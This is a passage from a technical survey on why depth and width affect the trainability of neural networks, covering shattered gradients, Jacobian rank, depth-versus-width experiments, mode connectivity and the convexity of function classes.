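Even gradients of a reasonable size can be useless if they change erratically from one input to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the derivative of randomly initialised ReLU networks with one input and one output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer of 200 neurons, the derivative varied like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise.

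They explain this by counting paths. The gradient at a given input is a sum over the paths whose neurons are all active for that input, and different paths have uncorrelated weights. The gradients at two inputs are therefore correlated only to the extent that the inputs share active paths. If each input activates half the neurons in every layer and a quarter of the neurons are active for both, the fraction of active paths the two inputs share halves with every layer, so the correlation over L layers is 2^(−L).

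Noisy gradients make training harder. The gradients of the examples in a batch largely cancel when averaged, and nearby points no longer have similar gradients, which methods such as momentum rely on.

Skip connections slow the decay considerably, particularly in combination with batch normalisation and a small factor on each residual branch. Balduzzi and colleagues derived the correlation for several designs. At 100 layers their formulas give:

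| Network | Correlation between gradients at two inputs |
|---|---|
| Plain | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Residual, no normalisation | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalisation | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, branches multiplied by 0.1 | 0.7 |

Another design weights the skip path by √(1 − 1/L) and the branch by √(1/L). The correlation then stays near 0.61 at any depth, but each layer contributes less as the network gets deeper.

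Balduzzi and colleagues also addressed shattered gradients without skip connections, by using pairs of ReLUs, max(0, z) and max(0, −z), with initial weights W and −W. Since W·max(0, z) − W·max(0, −z) = Wz, the network starts out exactly linear, and its gradient is the same for every input. It becomes nonlinear as training changes the two copies of W. On CIFAR-10, networks of up to 198 layers with this initialisation did about as well as residual networks. This is good evidence that shattered gradients cause much of the difficulty of training plain deep networks. However, the theory describes only the start of training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the gradient noise to diminish as training proceeds, and they leave open how it affects later training.

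### A Jacobian that loses rank

The Jacobian J in Kawaguchi and colleagues' formula also determines whether gradient descent can stall. Where J has rank n, the gradient is zero only when the error is zero.

A hidden layer with fewer neurons than training examples can be enough for a guarantee near initialisation. In *When Expressivity Meets Trainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied networks with one hidden layer of at least 2n/d neurons, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. For 1,000 examples with 100 inputs, this is 20 neurons. For certain smooth activations and a special random initialisation, they proved that the network can reach zero loss with hidden weights close to their initial values. In that region, every critical point whose output weights are all non-zero is a global minimum. They could not show that gradient descent stays in the region.

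Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, examine how extra layers affect J. They assume more input dimensions than training examples, and hidden layers as wide as the input. Linear regression already fits almost any such data exactly, so depth is not needed to fit the training data. They also construct zero-loss weights for deeper networks directly, without gradient descent.

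With one hidden layer and a smooth, strictly increasing activation, J has full rank for almost all data unless all the output weights are zero. With more layers, J has full rank for almost all data if every weight matrix after the first does, so each added layer brings another matrix that might not have full rank. In a chain of weights with one example whose input is 1, each entry of J is the product of all the weights except one, so J is zero whenever two weights are zero. The number of pairs that could be zero grows from one in a chain of two weights to three in a chain of three and 45 in a chain of ten.

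These rank-deficient settings have measure zero, and Chen and Moore expect practical gradient descent, which moves in discrete steps, to jump past them almost surely. But they think the theory of continuous descent may no longer describe the training path after such a jump. Descent is slow near these settings because J is almost rank-deficient. Depth also shrinks the gradient, which contains a product of up to one activation slope per hidden layer. If a smoothed ReLU has slope 0.01 for negative inputs, five neurons with negative inputs along a path multiply that path's contribution to the gradient by 10⁻¹⁰.

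Chen and Moore identify a way depth can hinder descent, but it is unclear how often this happens in practice. They report no training experiments and leave the geometry of the rank-deficient set to future work.

### Depth with aids

These obstacles make descent slow or unstable, but they are not local minima. Deep linear networks have the same problem with tiny gradients, yet they have no spurious minima. Removing the obstacles does not remove the spurious minima that networks with most activations can have at any depth.

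Initialisation, normalisation and skip connections all address the obstacles, but they don't work equally well alone. Without batch normalisation, most neurons in deep plain networks are either active for nearly all inputs, and so act linearly, or inactive for nearly all of them, and so contribute nothing. Batch normalisation makes most neurons active for about half the inputs, but gradients in plain networks then turn into noise. Skip connections preserve more of the correlation between gradients at different inputs, but without normalisation or rescaling the variance of the gradient doubles with every layer, a factor of about 10³⁰ over 100 layers. Multiplying each layer's output by 1/√2 fixes the variance, but the correlation still falls as (¾)^L with depth L.

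Claims that depth helps training therefore usually concern depth combined with such aids. The comparison with linear predictors also requires a skip connection or neurons that happen to act linearly. For a plain ReLU network, only the formula of Kawaguchi and colleagues still applies, and its terms are all zero when every neuron is inactive.

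## Experiments that vary depth and width

Experiments can test ordinary networks under ordinary training, where few of the theorems apply. But most experiments change several things at once, such as depth and the number of weights. Most of those below date from 2015 to 2022 and used image networks that are small by current standards.

### Counting minima in small networks

Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019), in *Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures*, looked for local minima in the loss of networks that learn XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. XOR has four training examples, and one hidden layer of two neurons can fit them. The networks had one, two or three hidden layers of 2, 4 or 20 neurons each, with ELU activations, a smoother variant of ReLU.

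The team explored each landscape with random walks. At every step, each weight moved in its downhill direction by a random amount up to a fixed limit, so the walk tended toward lower loss but never settled. The team then counted "attractors", the distinct loss values at which the gradient fell to zero.

With one hidden layer of width 2, the walks reached four attractors, three of them local minima with higher loss than the global minimum. At width 4 they reached three attractors, including two such local minima, and at width 20 they reached no such minima. Adding layers at width 2 did not reduce the number of attractors, which stayed at four with one, two or three hidden layers. But each added layer raised the largest gradients about tenfold, which Bosman and colleagues describe as sharpening the main attractor.

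The counts are rough because two separate minima with the same loss count as one attractor, and because the result depends on step size. For a network with one hidden layer of four neurons, walks with small steps found three attractors and those with larger steps found two. The chemistry-style searches described earlier, which counted individual minima and kept the number of weights fixed, found far more minima in deeper networks.

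Bosman and colleagues also ran the walks on MNIST. The table shows the average training accuracy at the end of the walks that used large steps and a wide range of starting weights.

| Neurons per hidden layer | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 15% |
| 100 | 87% | 91% |

Adding two layers hurt a lot at width 10 and helped slightly at width 100. These runs had only 100 steps, so the table shows how quickly descent makes progress but little about where it would end.

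Kawaguchi and colleagues tested their formula for the loss at a local minimum by computing its value in fully connected ReLU networks of many depths and widths. They used 5,000 synthetic examples with ten inputs, labelled by a tanh network with seven hidden layers of 50 neurons. They also used 10,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), shrunk to 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grey pixels. They trained every network for 40 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.01. The formula's value fell towards zero as either depth or width grew, both at the random initial weights and after training.

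This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula equals the loss only at a critical point, and the team did not check that training had reached one. At other points, the formula gives the error that would remain if one could combine the columns of the Jacobian freely to fit the targets. The Jacobian has one column per weight, and on the synthetic data a network of width 50 without biases has 550 weights with one hidden layer, 3,050 with two and 5,550 with three. With three layers there are more columns than examples, so the formula can give zero at random weights where the actual loss is high. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of depth from that of adding weights.

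### Deeper plain networks with higher training error

The best-known evidence against depth comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). He, Zhang and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Both networks used batch normalisation, the same initialisation and an initial learning rate of 0.1. The 34-layer network had higher training error throughout training.

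Overfitting cannot explain the deeper network's higher training error, because overfitting would lower it. A lack of expressive power cannot explain it either, because the deeper network can represent everything the shallower one can. Weights at least as good as the shallower network's therefore existed, but training did not find them. The problem remained with three times as many training steps.

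On CIFAR-10, the training error of plain networks rose as depth increased from 20 to 56 layers, and a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%. Skip connections reversed the trend without adding any weights. On ImageNet, increasing depth from 18 to 34 layers raised the validation error of plain networks from 27.9% to 28.5% but lowered that of residual networks from 27.9% to 25.0%. A residual network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1% on CIFAR-10.

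Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients made deep plain networks hard to train, because batch normalisation kept the gradients at a reasonable size. They conjectured that these networks converge exponentially slowly, and Shamir later proved this for linear networks of width one.

Part of the gap between plain and residual networks may come from the learning rate. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports a similar comparison on simplified networks, with ten runs of each type. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 in plain networks and from 0.055 to 0.083 in residual ones. However, the 44-layer plain network trained for the same number of epochs as the others at a tenth of their learning rate, because larger rates did not work for it.

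In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) trained one plain network at two learning rates. All the networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs.

| Layers | Skip connections | Initial learning rate | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.29% | 7.4% |
| 20 | No | 0.1 | 0.56% | 8.2% |
| 56 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.05% | 5.9% |
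| 56 | No | 0.1 | 6.49% | 13.3% |
| 56 | No | 0.01 | 0.70% | 10.8% |
| 110 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.04% | 5.8% |
| 110 | No | 0.01 | 8.73% | 16.4% |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the plain 56-layer network had almost 12 times the training error of the plain 20-layer one. At 0.01, the gap nearly vanished. He et al. started their plain networks at 0.1, so a lower rate might have reduced the degradation they saw at 56 layers, but it probably would not have removed the degradation at greater depths. The plain 110-layer network did badly even at 0.01, and Li et al. could not train a plain 156-layer network at any learning rate they tried.

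### Pictures of the landscape

Li and colleagues also plotted the loss landscapes of these networks. From the trained weights θ*, they chose two random directions δ and η and computed the loss F(θ* + αδ + βη) over a range of α and β.

Plots of the loss along random directions can mislead if the weights of two networks differ in scale. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves its function unchanged, but a step of fixed length is then relatively small in the first layer and large in the second. In a nine-layer network, turning on weight decay reversed which of two minima looked sharper. Li and colleagues therefore rescaled the random directions so that each neuron's part had the same length as that neuron's trained weights.

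Without skip connections, the landscape of the 20-layer network looked like a bowl. At 56 layers there were large rough regions where the gradient did not point towards the minimum, and at 110 layers the loss rose steeply in every direction shown. With skip connections, the area where the loss stayed below 0.1 had almost the same shape at 20 and 110 layers. Widening the layers also made the landscape smoother. The rough regions disappeared in 56-layer networks with up to eight times as many neurons per layer, and the widest of these had about 64 times as many weights.

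Li and colleagues suggest why the shape of the loss surface matters for training. The loss at random initial weights is usually below 2.5. In the smooth pictures the bowl extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so training probably starts inside it. In deep plain networks the bowl ends at a lower loss, and training probably starts in the rough region outside it. This remains a conjecture, because the pictures show the loss only near the trained weights, along random directions that capture almost none of the path that training takes.

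A two-dimensional slice also hides most of the curvature. The curvature in a random direction is roughly the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Suppose a network with 1,000 weights has curvature 0.1 in 999 directions and −1 in the other. The average is 0.099, so a random slice looks like a bowl, although the point is a strict saddle and the loss falls steeply in one direction. Every slice of a convex function is convex, so a non-convex slice shows that the full loss is non-convex, but a convex-looking slice is only weak evidence that the full loss is convex.

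Li and colleagues acknowledged this and computed the largest and smallest eigenvalues across their pictures. In the regions that looked convex, the negative eigenvalues were tiny compared with the positive ones, which makes the contrast between smooth and rough networks credible. It does not establish that the landscape is benign in any sense of the word, because the loss at an apparent minimum in a slice may still decrease in a direction outside the slice.

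### Straight lines between separately trained networks

Another way to compare landscapes is to train two copies of a network from different random starts and measure the loss on the straight line between their parameters. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the losses at its ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity.

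Two networks that differ only in the order of the neurons within a layer compute the same function, but the network halfway between them may not. For example, a network with two hidden neurons, max(0, x) with output weight 1 and max(0, −x) with output weight −1, computes f(x) = x. If we swap the neurons and average the new weights with the original ones, every weight becomes zero, so the averaged network outputs zero.

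Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that there is likely no barrier between SGD solutions once their neurons are suitably reordered. Their extensive experiments did not refute this.

Later tests showed that it depends on width:

- *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) covers fully connected networks of various depths and widths on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The barrier after reordering depended on both depth and width. It vanished in sufficiently wide networks, but in narrower ones the search found no reordering that removed it.
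- *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reports the same for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and ResNet-20. At their standard width a barrier remained, and it fell to zero as they got wider. ResNet-20 had to be 32 times as wide, which means roughly 1,000 times as many weights.
- Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied two-layer ReLU networks in the teacher–student setting. The barrier after reordering showed "double descent", a fall, a rise and a second fall as width increased, so a moderately wider network can have a higher barrier.

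Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that most of this evidence concerns pairs of networks. A reordering of neurons that aligns one network with a second may not align it with a third, so the evidence does not show that all solutions lie in one valley. They did find that loss barriers among three networks fall as width increases.

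*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (October 2025) found that enough width makes the reordering unnecessary. The base networks were a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, VGG-11 and ResNet-20. The table gives the test accuracy barrier for the widest versions, in percentage points.

| Network and data | Width multiplier | Without reordering | With reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
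| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The proposed explanation is that a very wide network uses only a small share of its neurons, and two separately trained networks mostly use different ones. Averaging their weights gives a network that contains both. Each layer halves the signal, so without biases or normalisation a network with four weight layers outputs an eighth of the average of the two original outputs. The predicted class stays right, but the loss is too high unless the output is rescaled. The study fitted the scale on a fifth of the test set and measured the loss on the rest.

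The result seems to require strong weight decay, which encourages networks to use few neurons. The main experiments used a weight decay of 0.003. With 0.0001, the barriers for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 were large, though an appendix reports the opposite trend for sufficiently wide networks.

Even when valleys are wide, some solutions are not linearly connected. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the barrier between two solutions of a multi-layer regression can be arbitrarily large. In the two-weight example, (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both have zero loss, but at their midpoint, (5.05, 5.05), the product of the weights is 25.5 instead of 1, and the loss, half the squared error, is about 300. Training from small weights never reaches such lopsided solutions. Low barriers between trained networks are thus evidence about the region where SGD ends up, and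 the rest of the landscape may look quite different.

### Transformers

Current language models are transformers. Their layers contain an attention step, which mixes information between words, and a small feed-forward network, each with a skip connection around it. Width here means the length of the vector passed from layer to layer.

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 transformers of different shapes on web text. They trained the 18 smaller ones, with 27 to 609 million weights, on 6.4 billion tokens (pieces of words) each. All models used the AdamW optimiser with the same peak learning rate, 0.0003, and the same random seed. The table shows the final loss, with dashes for shapes they did not train.

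| Layers | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 | Width 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.332 | 3.945 | 3.542 | 3.558 |
| 4 | – | 3.793 | – | 3.398 |
| 8 | 4.039 | 3.543 | 3.406 | 3.100 |
| 12 | – | 3.473 | – | 3.067 |
| 16 | 3.929 | 3.435 | 3.128 | 3.049 |
| 24 | – | 3.468 | – | – |
| 32 | – | 3.441 | – | – |

At 16 layers, the loss fell steadily with width. At width 512, it fell with depth up to 16 layers and was slightly higher at 24 and 32. Fahim and Karim conclude that every width has a critical depth beyond which extra layers do harm.

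The grid is weak evidence for this. It includes models deeper than 16 layers only at width 512, where the loss is 0.033 above the minimum at 24 layers and only 0.006 above it at 32 layers. With one seed per shape, it is unclear whether such differences would appear in a second run.

Larger runs, which hold the number of weights roughly constant, give clearer evidence against extreme depth. At about 1.1 billion weights, the loss was 2.847 with 12 layers, 2.821 with 24, 2.839 with 48 and 2.978 with 80. At about 3 billion, the best of five models had 40 layers and a loss of 2.519, while the deepest had 72 layers and a loss of 2.681. At about 7 billion, a 32-layer model reached 2.298 and a 64-layer model 2.417. (Fahim and Karim report the size of the 64-layer model as both 6.38 billion and 7.08 billion weights.) Very deep, narrow models did worse at each size, but at 1.1 billion weights the loss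 varied by less than 0.03 between 12 and 48 layers.

These results do not fit the paper's own rule of thumb, which is to use at most about 2.5 ln W layers at width W. The best 3-billion-weight model has a width of 2,432 and 40 layers, more than twice the 19 that the rule allows.

Fahim and Karim attribute the harm to "gradient starvation", a decay of the gradient as it travels back to the early layers. They measured the gradient after 1,000 training steps and found that, at width W, it shrinks by a factor of e over about 2.06·W^0.44 layers. At width 512 that is 32 layers, so the first layer of a 24-layer model still gets about half the gradient of the last. AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, which largely cancels a difference of that size. It is therefore doubtful that starvation explains a turning point at 16 layers.

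### What the comparisons mix together

**Expressive power and optimisation.** A network's final loss is the lowest loss its shape can reach plus the amount by which training misses it. Suppose a deep network ends at a loss of 0.10 and a shallow one with as many weights ends at 0.20. If their lowest possible losses are 0 and 0.15, training missed by 0.10 in the deep network and 0.05 in the shallow one, so the deep network reached a lower loss despite being harder to train. Comparing final losses at a fixed number of weights therefore doesn't show which network is easier to train. He et al. avoided this problem because their deeper network could represent everything the shallower one could, so its higher loss had to come from training.

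**Learning rates.** The largest stable learning rate depends on a network's shape. In the linear chains discussed earlier, it was five times smaller with ten layers than with two. Using one rate for a whole grid therefore favours the shapes it suits. The 56-layer plain network shows how large the effect can be. Fahim and Karim's grid also used a single rate, so it may also have favoured some shapes.

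**Training budgets.** If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the results may not show whether a network is stuck or just slow. This is a serious problem when studying depth, because degenerate saddles can make a ten-layer chain look stuck for millions of steps before it reaches zero loss. Fixed budgets can also put larger networks at a disadvantage if they need more data to benefit from their size.

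### A design that would separate them

One could separate these effects in a small teacher–student experiment. The teacher could be a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 11 neurons each, one output and no biases. One would use it to label 5,000 random inputs, then train students of five shapes on the labeled data.

| Hidden layers of the student | Weights | Change from the teacher's shape |
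|---|---|---|
| 2 of 11 | 242 | None |
| 2 of 22 | 726 | Wider |
| 6 of 11 | 726 | Deeper |
| 2 of 11, then 4 of 11 without activation | 726 | Deeper, same function class |
| 6 of 22 | 2,662 | Wider and deeper |

Every student can represent the teacher exactly, because spare neurons can output zero and spare layers can pass their input on unchanged. The lowest possible loss is therefore zero for all five, so any remaining loss is a failure of training. Three of the students have the same number of weights, so differences among them come from shape alone. The training set has more examples than any student has weights, which makes it hard to reach zero loss by memorising.

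The training procedure would then need four parts:

1. Tune the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights separately for each shape, and rerun the best setting with new random seeds.
2. Let each run continue until its loss falls below a small threshold or stops improving. Record how many runs succeed and how many steps they take, and extend the runs that stall.
3. Where a run stalls, measure the gradient and the lowest curvature. Safran and Shamir's check for true minima in two-layer networks is a stricter version of this.
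4. Also start each deeper student from a trained shallow one, with the extra layers set to pass their input on. If its loss stays low from there but not from random weights, the difficulty lies in finding the solution.

If the student with six layers of width 11 did worse than the student with two, even at its best learning rate and without a time limit, depth itself would be an obstacle to training. If the gap closed after tuning, the learning rate would have been the cause. Repeating the experiment with several teachers would show whether the result depends on one easy target.

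The lowest possible loss on natural data is unknown, but networks of the same width can still be compared, because the best loss of a deeper network is no higher than the loss of a trained shallower one. For transformers, a first step would be to rerun the 16-, 24- and 32-layer models at width 512, using several seeds, a learning rate tuned for each depth and a few token budgets.

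## How the set of representable functions shapes the landscape

Changing a network's depth or width changes which functions it can represent and how its weights produce them, both of which affect the landscape. The parameter–function map μ takes the weights θ to the function the network computes, and the loss ℓ assigns that function a number. The usual losses are convex in the function, so ℓ alone has no spurious minima. Any spurious minimum of F(θ) = ℓ(μ(θ)) therefore comes from μ or from the shape of the function class, the set of functions μ can reach.

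The chain rule separates the two sources. On n training examples only the n outputs matter, so each function is a point in n-dimensional space. Let J again be the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights, and g the gradient of ℓ with respect to the outputs. Then

∇F(θ) = Jᵀg.

If g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, is zero, no model of any kind could have a lower loss. At any other critical point, g is perpendicular to every direction in which small changes to the weights move the outputs. Either no direction within the set of representable functions lowers the loss from that point, or one does but small changes to these weights cannot move the outputs along it.

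The Hessian of the loss is Jᵀ(∇²ℓ)J + Σᵢ gᵢ∇²fᵢ, where fᵢ is the output on example i, gᵢ is the derivative of ℓ with respect to fᵢ, and J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The first term has no negative eigenvalues because ℓ is convex. Any negative curvature that allows escape from a saddle point therefore comes from the second term, which depends on the curvature of the map from parameters to outputs.

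### Pure and spurious critical points

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, call a critical point θ pure if μ(θ) is also a critical point of the loss on the function class, and spurious if it is not. This definition does not depend on the value of the loss, so a local minimum that is not global, usually called spurious, can be pure in their sense.

In the two-weight example, the map sends (w₁, w₂) to the product p = w₁w₂, and the class is the whole number line. As a function of p, the loss ½(p − 1)² has only one critical point, at p = 1, so the saddle at the origin is a spurious critical point. For any ε ≠ 0, the point (0, ε) computes the same function as the origin but has a non-zero gradient, (−ε, 0). These points lie arbitrarily close to the origin, so it must be a saddle, by the argument used earlier for the chain of three weights. More generally, Trager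 and colleagues prove that a critical point of any smooth network is a saddle if non-critical points that compute the same function lie arbitrarily close to it.

If a critical point is pure, every setting of the weights that computes the same function is also critical. Suppose a model has one weight t, and its outputs on two training examples are 2cos t and sin t, which trace an ellipse as t varies. With targets 0 and 0.5, the sum of squared errors has one local minimum at the top of the ellipse, where it is 0.25, and another at the bottom, where it is 2.25. The minimum at the bottom is a pure critical point because the derivative of the outputs with respect to t is never zero. If the first output were cos t, the ellipse would be a circle, and the loss would be highest at the bottom.

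Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, give two tests that depend on the map alone:

- Local minima over the weights correspond to local minima over the class, for every continuous loss, exactly where the map is open. This means that small changes to the weights reach all nearby functions in the class.
- Critical points over the weights correspond to critical points over the class, for every differentiable loss, exactly where the derivative of the map reaches every direction in which the class extends.

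The two-weight map passes the first test at the origin, because small weights give small products of either sign, but it fails the second. A single ReLU neuron with p = w₂·max(0, w₁) fails both tests wherever w₁ is negative, because small changes to the weights leave p at zero. The half-plane of spurious minima described earlier therefore comes from the map rather than from the class of representable functions, which is again the whole number line.

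Smooth activations can cause the same problem. Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann (2020), in *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks*, studied two-layer networks with activation z², which compute Σⱼ vⱼ(wⱼ·x)². This equals xᵀAx for some symmetric matrix A. With at least as many neurons as inputs, A can be any symmetric matrix, so the set of representable functions is convex. Yet at any width, if the target's matrix is positive definite, the loss has a local minimum wherever all the wⱼ are zero and all the vⱼ are negative. This is because nearby parameters can only produce outputs of zero or below, while the targets are positive.

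Kazemipour and colleagues add one trainable term, α‖x‖², to the output. With at least as many neurons as inputs, this term doesn't let the network represent any new functions, but SGD with small steps then converges to a global minimum from almost every random start. The critical points to rule out are those where the matrix S = Σᵢ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, with rᵢ the error on example i, has no two eigenvalues of opposite sign. The derivative with respect to α is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of S, so that sum is zero at every critical point. If no two eigenvalues have opposite signs, they must then all be zero, so S = 0, which is the condition for a global minimum.

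### Matrices of bounded rank

A deep linear network with a bottleneck of width r represents the matrices of rank at most r. This set is not convex. For example, when r = 1, it contains the 2 × 2 matrices with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1) and zeros elsewhere, but not their midpoint, which has rank 2.

Trager and colleagues show that a critical point is a saddle if the network's matrix has rank below r there and the loss is not already at its minimum over all matrices. The reason is the same as for the origin in the two-weight example. With a smooth convex loss, a spurious minimum must therefore have rank r. At rank r, the derivative of the map reaches every direction in the class, so the minimum is pure. This explains Zhang's result that only the smallest width matters, not the number of layers. Without a bottleneck, the class contains all matrices and is convex, which gives Laurent and von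 Brecht's theorem.

With a bottleneck, squared error is a special case. Suppose a linear network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs is trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with targets (1, 0) and (0, 0.9). The best matrix overall is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.9, but the network can only represent matrices of rank at most 1. Among rank-1 matrices, the loss has two critical points. One keeps the entry 1 and has loss 0.81, and the other keeps 0.9 and has loss 1. Gradually rotating the second solution into the first lowers the loss steadily, with a value of about 0.91 halfway. In general, if the target matrix has k different positive singular values, there is one critical point of rank r for each choice of r of them, and only the one that keeps the r largest is a local minimum.

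If the squared errors on the two zero targets count twice, the loss is still convex and quadratic in the outputs, but the halfway point has loss 1.36 and both solutions are local minima. At the solution that keeps 0.9, raising the missing entry from 0 to a small a reduces that entry's squared error by about 2a. Rank 1 then forces the two off-diagonal entries to have the product 0.9a. Their errors add at least 1.8a under plain squared error, so the total loss can fall, but at least 3.6a under the new loss, so it rises.

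Trager and colleagues tested how typical this is with 3 × 3 matrices of rank 1. They drew 2,000 random targets and measured the error after a random linear transformation. The loss had more than one local minimum on the class in 1,403 cases and four in 33. They had expected the change because an arbitrarily small distortion of squared error raises the number of complex critical points from 3 to 39.

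The map from weights to matrices still affects the shape of the set of minima. For a matrix of rank r, the weight settings that compute it form 2ᵇ separate pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers of width exactly r. A chain of ten weights has nine hidden layers of width one, so its global minima form 512 pieces, one for each combination of signs that gives the right product. Adding one neuron to every hidden layer connects all the pieces.

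### Adding neurons

The set of functions that networks with one hidden layer can represent is convex if the width is unlimited. Placing a network with m₁ neurons beside one with m₂ and averaging their outputs gives a network with m₁ + m₂ neurons. *Convex Neural Networks* (Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues, 2005) turned this into a training method. The hidden layer is treated as containing every possible neuron, so only the output weights are learned, and the loss is convex in those weights. With the hinge loss and an L1 penalty on the output weights, some global minimum uses at most n + 1 neurons, where n is the number of training examples.

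Their algorithm adds one neuron at a time, picking the one whose outputs best match the remaining errors, and then readjusts all the output weights. When no neuron matches the errors by more than the penalty strength, the network is at the global minimum. Finding the best neuron is the hard part. For neurons that output only +1 or −1, it requires finding the linear classifier with the lowest weighted error, which is NP-hard as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs, it takes about n³ operations for n training examples.

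*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) treats the hidden layer as a distribution of neurons. The network's output is an average over this distribution, so the loss is convex along mixtures, in which one group of neurons loses weight as another gains it. But gradient descent continuously moves the neurons the network already has, and the loss can still have many local minima along such movements.

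The ellipse shows both effects. Two copies of the model each contribute half of the output, and both start at the bottom, where a single copy is stuck. If they move in opposite directions by an angle δ, the first output stays at zero and the second becomes −cos δ. The loss is then (cos δ + 0.5)², which falls from 2.25 at δ = 0 to zero at δ = 120°. The set of representable functions is now the filled ellipse, which is convex, and the former minimum is a saddle. Without a disturbance, both copies still stay at the bottom.

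Chizat and Bach prove that descent reaches a global minimum under these main conditions, along with some technical ones:

1. The number of neurons goes to infinity, and the steps are infinitesimal.
2. The loss is convex and smooth in the output, and a neuron's contribution scales with its weights. For ReLU, doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its contribution by four.
3. The initial neurons are spread widely enough. For ReLU, they cover a whole sphere around the origin.
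4. The distribution of neurons converges to a limit. Chizat and Bach assume this and could not prove it in the cases of interest.

For ReLU, the theorem also needs a smoother parameterisation of the same functions, because the gradient jumps at ReLU's kink. The theorem does not give a finite width that is sufficient. In a small test where the teacher network had four ReLU neurons, gradient descent failed with 5 student neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100.

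### Fixed width

*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves that the set of functions a network can represent at a fixed depth and width is convex only if the activation is a polynomial. A single ReLU neuron can compute max(0, x) or max(0, −x), but their midpoint, |x|/2, needs two neurons. For ReLU and most other common activations, the set is not even approximately convex. Multiplying two functions in the set by 100 gives two more functions in the set, and the new pair's midpoint is 100 times as far from the set as the original pair's.

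The class is also not closed, so a sequence of networks can approach a function that no network in the class computes. For example, two ReLU neurons give max(0, kx) − max(0, kx − 1), which climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/k. Its squared distance to a step function is 1/(3k), which goes to zero as k grows, but no ReLU network computes the step itself. Because the class doesn't contain the step, the loss for fitting it has no minimum, and a search for the best approximation must send the weights to infinity. Petersen and colleagues show that bounding the weights makes the class closed. The class of two-layer ReLU networks is also closed if distance is measured by the largest error instead of the average.

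These theorems concern functions on a continuous range of inputs, so they apply mainly to the population loss. For the training loss, a layer with m ≥ n neurons can usually produce any n outputs, and the set of all such outputs is convex. Trager and colleagues point out that every critical point that isn't a global minimum is then a spurious critical point. An earlier example had exponential neurons, inputs −1, 0 and 1, and a spurious minimum at any width. At that minimum, the image of J is spanned by (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1), and the error, (1, −2, 1), is perpendicular to both.

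### Adding layers

Extra layers let a network compose functions instead of adding them. Stacking networks that compute f and h gives h(f(x)). This does not imply that the set of representable functions is convex. A ReLU network with one input and one neuron per layer computes only monotone functions at any depth, because composing monotone functions gives a monotone function. Such a network can compute max(0, x) or max(0, −x), but not their average, |x|/2.

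Unlimited depth does give a convex class if each layer has a few more neurons. Three ReLU neurons per layer are enough for one input on a bounded interval. One neuron carries the input forward, one keeps a running total, and one computes the next term, so the network can add up any number of terms in sequence. But the argument about distributions does not carry over, because the output is an average over neurons but not over layers. Chizat and Bach left networks with several hidden layers to future work.

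### Is convexity the property that matters?

The cases so far show that a convex class is neither necessary nor sufficient for a landscape without spurious minima.

| Model | Class convex? | Loss | Spurious minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, trained output weights | Yes | Any convex | None |
| Deep linear, no bottleneck | Yes | Smooth, convex | None |
| Deep linear, bottleneck | No | Squared error | None |
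| Deep linear, bottleneck | No | Distorted squared error | Common in tests |
| Two layers, activation z², at least as many neurons as inputs | Yes | Squared error | At any width |

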